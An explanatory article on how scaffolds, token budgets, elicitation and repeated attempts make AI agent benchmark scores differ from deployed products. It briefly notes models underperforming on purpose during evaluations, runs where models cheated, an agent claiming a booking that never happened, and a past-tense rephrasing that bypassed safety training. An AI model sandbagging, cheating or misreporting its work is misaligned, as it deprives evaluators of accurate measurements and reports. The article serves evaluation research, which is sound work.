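# Why AI agents' benchmark scores and the capability of deployed AI products differ

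## What does a score on an agent benchmark measure?

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, takes in the results, and continues until the work is done. Its core is a language model, a neural network that receives text and produces text. A scaffold is the software around the model that makes it an agent by supplying prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Many authors call this software a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a field that does not clearly distinguish such terms, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study how scaffolds affect scores, treat the two words as synonyms.

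A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmark results when they decide whether a model is fit for release. A score measures the model and its scaffold together, though most readers take it as a fact about the model alone. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People who use a model through a product may be using it with yet another scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

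### One coding task, step by step

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a simple agent loop in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and acting. Earlier methods had models do one or the other. Formally, *ReAct* expands the agent's set of actions A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. Text from L doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the agent's context and can guide the next action.

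A task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* can illustrate where the scaffold is involved. A login system lets people in when the password field is empty, and the agent must fix the bug. Suppose the agent is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its loop in detail.

Before the model receives the task, Codex assembles a prompt. The prompt contains instructions written for the particular model, a list of tools, the folders the agent may write to, the rules for when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory, followed by the user's request. A tool is a function that the model can call by name. The Codex list includes a shell for running commands, a planning tool and web search, and users can add more. The model does not choose any of this, and another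 scaffold would give it different instructions and tools. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, describes a coding setup whose only tool runs bash commands. Gundlach and colleagues note that other scaffolds supply pre-written guides to particular kinds of task or let the model call other models.

The model then processes the prompt, a step called inference. Software first converts the text into tokens, short pieces represented as integers, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one inference call can hold. Many current models also write out private reasoning before they answer, and the person running the model controls how much through a setting called reasoning effort. On the leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a small coding benchmark, "low", "medium" and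 "high" mean 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens for models from developers other than OpenAI, so even the high setting allows only about 3,000 words. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model's effective capabilities can change after initial training, since more computation during inference improves results on hard problems.

Suppose that the model's first output is a command to read the file that handles logins. The model cannot open the file itself. It produces text in an agreed format, and Codex has to recognise the command and run it. The scaffold also determines what the agent can access. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, and depending on the user's settings it asks for approval first. Tools that users connect from other servers are outside this sandbox and need their own guardrails. The scaffold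 also determines what happens when the model's output is garbled. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count parsing and retrying as harness choices, along with context construction, tool handling, summarising and stopping.

Codex next appends the contents of the file to the prompt and queries the model again. The new prompt repeats the old one in full and adds the reasoning, the command and its result. Apart from this record the model has no memory of the run. Zhang and colleagues express the point as

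a_t ~ π_θ(· | c(s_t)).

At step t, the model π with trained weights θ samples an action a_t based on c(s_t), the part of the run's full state s_t that the scaffold puts into the context. Two scaffolds with different functions c will therefore give the same model different information about the same state. For example, some scaffolds keep the model's private reasoning from earlier steps available at later ones, which is called retained reasoning. Codex does this by sending the reasoning back in encrypted form.

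An agent's history grows with each tool call, and a single request can involve hundreds of calls, enough to exhaust the context window, so the scaffold has to cut something. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set number of tokens. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction by hand, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now automatically calls an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list that includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. The model must find again whatever the substitute omits, or do without it. Compaction and retained reasoning can have large effects on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines these two settings with the model held fixed.

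After editing the login code and running the tests, the model writes a message that contains no tool call. Codex treats this message as the end of the turn and hands control back to the user, who can object. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram and then complains that it is missing the bike shed, so the loop starts again with the whole conversation in the prompt. The coding benchmark has no user to object. In the EvalScope setup, the model submits its work by printing a fixed phrase followed by a patch, which lists its changes to the code. An evaluator may also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the agent can read and write in one attempt. A run that reaches this limit stops, even if the next command would have fixed the login.

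Software separate from the agent runs the tasks, grades them and records the results. SWE-bench Verified uses real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. In Anthropic's example of a coding task, a fix for a login fault must pass two tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing value. For illustration, the example adds other checks, such as whether the security log records a blocked attempt and whether a second model approves of the code's quality. A sound grader checks the outcome, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. But a grader can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designer had foreseen.

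An agent's results vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task, and the reported score depends on how they count successes. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries, written pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, written pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 matters to a programmer who can test three patches and keep the one that works, while a company whose agent answers customers has more reason to look at pass^3.

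### Four figures for one model

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. If H also includes the tools, budgets and safeguards, people who ask how good a single model is may have any of at least four figures in mind.

| Figure | Tasks | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling score, C | The benchmark's | The best of all configurations tried |
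| Standard-scaffold score | The benchmark's | One fixed scaffold, the same for every model |
| Deployed score, D | The benchmark's | The scaffold, tools, limits and safeguards of the product |
| Success rate in use, U | Those that users bring | The product as people use it |

C is a lower bound on what the model could do, because somebody may find a better configuration. The standard-scaffold score is meant for comparing models and can be well below C. Gundlach and colleagues similarly advise leaderboard designers to fix the scaffold that people will actually use if they want to learn how models will perform in typical deployment, and to run several scaffolds and take the best result if they want to learn the maximum.

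The distance from the ceiling to real use then splits into two parts:

C − U = (C − D) + (D − U).

C − D comes from configuration, since the tasks stay the same and only the system around the model changes. D − U comes from tasks and users. The product stays the same, but people give it work that differs from the benchmark's tasks, describe that work less carefully than a benchmark's author would, and judge the result by their own standards.

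For example, suppose that a model scores 80% on a coding benchmark in its best configuration and 70% on the same tasks inside a product, and that the product's users get what they wanted on 45% of their requests. Configuration accounts for 10 points of the 35-point gap, and tasks and users account for the other 25. Now suppose that the only published score is 65%, from a standard scaffold. The visible gap shrinks to 20 points. The product's scaffold scores 5 points higher than the evaluator's, so the whole shortfall comes from the tasks and users, but a reader who sees only the published score might well attribute it to a weakened product.

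The equation is true by definition, whatever the numbers are, so it doesn't identify causes. It also means little unless someone grades U by a standard close to the benchmark's. If the product adopted the best configuration, it would not necessarily gain 10 points on real work. Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds across several benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold could help some models and hurt others, and that the pattern differed between benchmarks. A configuration that adds 10 points on one set of tasks might add 20 on another, or none.

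D is hard to obtain because someone has to run the benchmark inside the product, with the product's limits and safeguards switched on, and people seldom do. Some results come close, such as the runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the data that Gundlach and colleagues use. More often, readers cannot tell which figure a published score represents. Zhang and colleagues observe that evaluators rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant across comparisons. They are arguing a position, but readers can easily check the complaint against any leaderboard that lists models without their scaffolds.

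### The evaluation gap

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped prepare, a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report calls this the "evaluation gap" and traces it to three limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are supposed to measure. On a multiple-choice test, for example, shortcuts may inflate a model's score. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Scores can also understate capability, since experiments have found models underperforming during evaluations.

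Scores also predict behaviour poorly even when the benchmark is sound. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. Across more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses. The evidence for coding agents is less dramatic. One study found that an agent's working code still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

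No test before release can anticipate every way a system will fail, because people use general-purpose systems for too many things. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, and a tester could check for this only after thinking of it.

These three limitations mostly affect D − U. A contaminated benchmark raises C and D equally, so the inflation cancels out of C − D, but the product performs worse in use than its score suggests. The same is true of a benchmark that measures the wrong skill, or of a failure that appears only when real patients ask the questions. A developer could fix all three without changing C − D, which reflects the difference between the evaluator's scaffold and the product's.

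A common explanation for C − D is that companies deploy their models in weaker scaffolds than evaluators use. Comparing D with the ceiling, C, can hardly disprove this, because a product that outscored every evaluator would itself set the ceiling. Comparing D with the scores that evaluators obtain on the same tasks with their own scaffolds could disprove it.

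## How do evaluators find the most a model can do?

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. An evaluator tests the model with basic tools and a small budget, and the model fails. The government may conclude that the model needs no special protections, even though an attacker who spent more could succeed with it. Evaluators who want to avoid this false assurance try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, which is called elicitation.

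The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the UK government. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how testing with too few tokens can understate a model's ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, and the difference could take it past a threshold that matters for security decisions.

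METR, a research non-profit, uses upper estimates of a model's ability to argue that the model is safe enough. In November 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. Under pessimistic assumptions, METR projected that the trend would reach 13 hours 25 minutes in six months. Because it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, it concluded that further development along that trend would pose little risk.

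This argument fails if the first estimate is far too low. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations and argue that evaluators cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because an agent that takes over a test network without cheating has shown that it can, while a failure may be due to the model or the setup.

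### Tools, settings and avoidable failures

Evaluators usually supply a shell and a code interpreter, and often a browser, because missing tools can make a task impossible. When METR reviewed failed runs, it found that some tasks required abilities the agent did not have and others had ambiguous instructions. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting runs in which the model cheated as successes would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still well short of 20 hours. Some evaluators also test models with their safeguards switched off, because a refusal can hide an ability.

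Other failures come from the agent but look avoidable. In its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o, METR sorted failed runs by cause and found that bad reasoning accounted for about 28% of failures. In runs where the model suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, often just before submitting, METR's staff regenerated the model's action until it no longer contained this mistake, then let the run continue. This method estimates how much the agent might improve with better elicitation, but a person had to spot each mistake, so the repaired runs do not show what the agent could do alone.

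An evaluator who keeps fixing failures on the same tasks may produce a scaffold that works only on those tasks. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes of METR describes a protocol that guards against this. The evaluator removes spurious failures on a development set of tasks, then runs the agent on a separate test set and checks for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

Evaluators also turn up reasoning effort. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used high settings and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, about four times the "high" setting on the SWE-bench Verified Mini leaderboard. They chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, reportedly peaks there. The highest setting is therefore not always the best, and they cite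 other work in which longer runs made performance worse.

Evaluators can also write a scaffold for a particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues use CORE-Bench results from both CORE-agent, a scaffold specific to that benchmark, and a generalist scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. To search the internet, for example, the model has to write and run a program. Many of the specialist scaffolds are also quite general, so the distinction between specialist and generalist scaffolds is less sharp than it sounds.

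### Triframe: several model calls for one action

Evaluators can also use more computation to choose each action. METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and a more elaborate one called Triframe. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains how Triframe works and compares both scaffolds with commercial ones.

When an agent using Triframe works on the login system that lets people in without a password, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action. It might recommend reproducing the fault before changing any code. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, such as reading the login file, running the existing tests, or immediately rewriting the password check. Several raters, also working in parallel, compare the proposals, and Triframe executes only the action with the highest rating. If that action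 is running the tests, the agent sees the results, and the procedure starts again for the next action.

Triframe's advisor, actors and raters are all calls to the same model, so they add no knowledge that the model lacks. Triframe should therefore help most when a model is better at recognising a good action than at producing one on the first try. It also uses more model calls than ReAct. With three actors and three raters, for example, each action would take seven calls instead of one.

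METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. But in METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator therefore has to try both scaffolds rather than assume the more elaborate one will do better.

### Repeated attempts

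The calculation of pass@3 extends to any number k of independent attempts, each with probability p of success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.3), ten attempts (k = 10) all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Its pass@10, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore about 97%, even though it fails most attempts.

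The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model averages 30% on a benchmark because it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts at every task would still give a score of 30%.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how much a result depends on whether evaluators report the best attempt or the average. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

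The three successes show that the model can take over this network, while the average shows what a typical run achieves. An evaluator who had made only two attempts might have missed the capability, since at a 30% success rate both would fail 49% of the time. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

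Pass@k is most relevant to an attacker who can retry freely. AISI's range makes retrying easy because it has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a well-defended network, a failed first attempt might lead the defenders to block the next one. The attempts would then not be independent, and the formula would overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

When the total budget is fixed, more attempts also mean less computation for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a question as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. With ten runs, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. A difficult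 proof or program may need more tokens than a tenth of the budget provides.

They also let agents submit several answers within a run. In one condition, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other, whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points in the first condition and 25.2 in the second. Feedback on correctness is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests, but less so for someone asking an expert question, who has no answer key. A run also counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

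### How to tell whether the budget was too small

To find out whether a token budget was large enough, evaluators plot the score against tokens spent. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, let s_i be the final score of run i, and κ_i the number of tokens at which the run first reaches that score. The curve for N runs is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t),

where the last factor is 1 if the run has reached its score by t tokens and 0 otherwise. Runs that have not yet succeeded count as failures. A single set of long runs thus gives an approximate score for every smaller budget. It is only approximate because an agent that knows its limit may behave differently as it approaches it. METR saw the scores of some models jump at the very end of the budget, after a reminder to submit.

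If the curve is flat at its right-hand end, more tokens would probably add little under the same setup. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

If an agent scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, its score is rising by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when this rate is below 1 point.

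Their results varied greatly between benchmarks. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
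| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The small gains in software engineering also need careful interpretation because evaluators already tend to use large budgets there. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. By contrast, HealthBench scores leveled off within the usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

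On AISI's cyber tasks, success rates kept rising as the token budget grew. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

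METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI acknowledges that the large gains on cyber tasks may not extend to all software engineering. A flat curve can be misleading if the scaffold causes it, for instance by summarising the agent's history badly or limiting the number of turns.

Finding the token budget at which a model's score stops rising is expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as more runs succeed,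 and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway.

AISI runs its cyber time-horizon tests with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models released at different times. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### What evaluators have learned since 2023

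Researchers knew early on that a finished model could improve a great deal without large-scale retraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training. They compared these by estimating how much more training computation would give the same benefit. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results, not new experiments.

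In 2024 evaluators began to treat elicitation as a problem for safety testing. According to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), METR's work that year showed that better elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than a newer version of the model. That November, Apollo Research (2024), another evaluator of advanced models, introduced the term "evals gap". *Frontier Lag* uses it for the gap between what a model shows in a bare test and what it can do with better elicitation. Apollo meant something broader. It warned that the available safety evaluations were too few and not good enough to identify models' capabilities robustly, and that policymakers underestimated how long better ones take to develop.

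*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Pimpale and colleagues, quantified the effect of elicitation on SWE-bench Verified scores. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models with a simple scaffold of their own, and for high elicitation, they took other groups' best results from the public leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, according to Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best scores would reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, much closer to the higher forecast.

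Elicitation can matter more for a more capable model. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by as much as 28 points between scaffolds, more than the scores of the smaller Claude models. Starace had predicted the opposite, since a capable model should need less help. Some of the variation between scaffolds may come from tools, because the ReAct agent had a different set from the others. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off, so none of the scores is a ceiling.

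Extra tokens mostly added cost for older models, which soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. According to AISI, this changed for cyber tasks in November 2025, and the newest models have since made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that scores level off at some budget in every period, but that this budget has grown over time. An evaluator who reuses last year's limit may therefore underestimate this year's model, even if the limit was generous when they chose it.

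### The limits of a ceiling score

A ceiling score depends on which configurations evaluators try, and outside evaluators may not know of the best ones. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also considered whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have underperformed on purpose. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but described its evidence as weak.

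Changing the testing software can change a model's score, even when the change isn't meant to elicit better performance. When METR switched from its own software to Inspect, a widely used framework from AISI, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but it did not identify the cause.

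Evaluators can also overestimate the most a model can do. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent that performs each task as well as the best real agent did. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR points out that this method selects whichever agent was luckiest on each task after the results are in, and doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to this level with one attempt per task.

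A scaffold tuned to one benchmark may also work poorly on other kinds of tasks. Barnes's separate test set can reveal that a scaffold works only on the development tasks, but the test tasks are usually of the same kind. A scaffold for SWE-bench Verified can instruct the agent to find the cause of an issue, write a patch and stop, because a fixed set of tests determines whether the patch is right. The same instructions could work badly for a programmer if the request is vague, the project has no tests, or the agent should ask a question before changing any code.

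## How much does the scaffold change the score of the same model?

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Such comparisons have found score differences ranging from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points, and much larger differences in cost.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the data comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests many models and scaffolds with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Before HAL, researchers had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

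HAL keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark. A scaffold needs only one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software starts the virtual machines, records every model call and its cost, and grades the result. So if the same model scores differently in two scaffolds, the grading and the hardware are unlikely to be the cause.

Only three of the nine benchmarks in the study allow a comparison of scaffolds on the same model, because the others had a single scaffold. Two of the three are CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research from its code, and SWE-bench Verified Mini. On both, Kapoor and colleagues compared a specialist scaffold with a generalist one. The specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialist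 would win at least this often about 7% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they reuse the same 45 or 50 tasks and some involve the same model at two reasoning settings. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The third benchmark, Online Mind2Web, consists of tasks on live websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which automates a browser, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues also report that BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so the ninefold cost difference is not due to the scaffold alone.

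The logs show some of the ways a scaffold can lower a model's score. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research questions, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a problem with their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks.

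Kapoor and colleagues also compared high reasoning effort with low or none in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. With high effort, accuracy was the same or lower in 21 of them. Their abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not hold for the larger budgets that evaluators now use.

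### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL data on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy. They estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so the switch equalled roughly two years of progress. Other switches helped much less. The specialist scaffold had mixed effects on GAIA. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models cheaper and more accurate.

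Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. Their starting point was a regression that predicts accuracy p from price and benchmark:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b · log(price) + benchmark effect.

The left-hand side, the logit of p, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added either a separate term for each model or one for each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the fit more.

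One weakness of this comparison is that most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The benchmark term prevents the regression from crediting a scaffold for easy tasks, which is why Gundlach and colleagues included it. But a specialist scaffold's term has to fit results on only one benchmark, while a model's term has to fit results on many. If a model is good at coding and bad at browsing, its single term can capture only its average performance. The scaffold terms are therefore more flexible, which may explain part of their advantage. The price term may also absorb some of the models' contribution, to the extent that better models cost more.

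The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the other scaffolds would have looked far better compared with a baseline that couldn't use tools. They call their analysis a first pass, and Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reached a different result with a larger set of HAL data. They analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, in 13 scaffolds. They estimated the effects of tasks, models, scaffolds and benchmarks together, without controlling for price, and found a probability of about 50% that overall differences between models were larger than those between scaffolds. The HAL data therefore show that scaffolds can matter a great deal, but not that they generally matter more than models.

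### Three smaller comparisons

Three other studies compared scaffolds directly. Starace used GAIA. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) used tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) used part of Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Largest difference for one model |
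|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139, with three attempts each | 23 points, or 28 without certain API errors |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 15, with one attempt each | 27 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 8 points |

Starace compared a ReAct loop, a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting. One of his four hypotheses, all stated in advance, was that at least one model's score would vary by 10 points or more across scaffolds on GAIA's easier questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by 23. He also expected stronger models to vary less, but this did not hold on the harder questions. He expected the three-role scaffold to beat ReAct only on the harder questions. There it scored 14 points higher than ReAct for Claude Opus 4.7 (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and 11 points higher for Haiku (2 to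 20), but its advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fourth hypothesis was that planning first would help with tasks that involve reading files. The data supported this in only one of ten comparisons, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's API. Only 16 of the questions came with documents, so this was a weak test.

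The same fault makes the effect of the scaffold on Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions less certain. The model scored 84% in its best scaffold and 56% in its worst, but this 28-point difference excludes the affected runs. When Starace counted them as failures, the difference fell to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with a planning step, so counting the runs as failures understates those scaffolds' scores. Excluding the runs could overstate the scores if the fault was more common on difficult questions. The true difference may be between 14 and 28 points.

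GPT-5.5's best and worst scores differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Chance alone tends to produce a difference of a few points between the best and worst of three scores, because that difference can never be negative.

Chance is a bigger problem in the tau-bench test. With 15 tasks, a difference of 27 points is only four tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the scaffolds, and they acknowledge that the noise was about as large as the spread in scores. Testing four scaffolds on three models also gives 18 comparisons between scaffolds on the same model, and the largest of 18 noisy differences is usually an overestimate. One of the four was a few-shot scaffold, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had discarded the few-shot scaffold in tau-bench's official code because its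 examples included tasks from the benchmark. If the later test used the same examples, some of its scores could be inflated.

The 8 points in the Terminal-Bench Pro study also correspond to four tasks, out of 50. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Only the largest difference in pass rate had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. But the scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task. They also failed in different ways, and each scaffold's pattern was the same for both models. Goose mostly made reasoning errors, OpenHands often failed to check its work or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. The pass rates might therefore have differed more under a tighter limit on tokens, turns or time.

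### Why the results differ

A comparison that includes a poor scaffold will show a large effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, including six entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6%. Most of this 20-point range comes from one entry for SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold. The other five lie between 49.0% and 53.6%. The SWE-agent entry is dated June 2024, so it apparently also used an older version of the model than the October 2024 one the survey specifies for other entries. Vats and Golev compared three general coding scaffolds, which may be one reason they found smaller differences.

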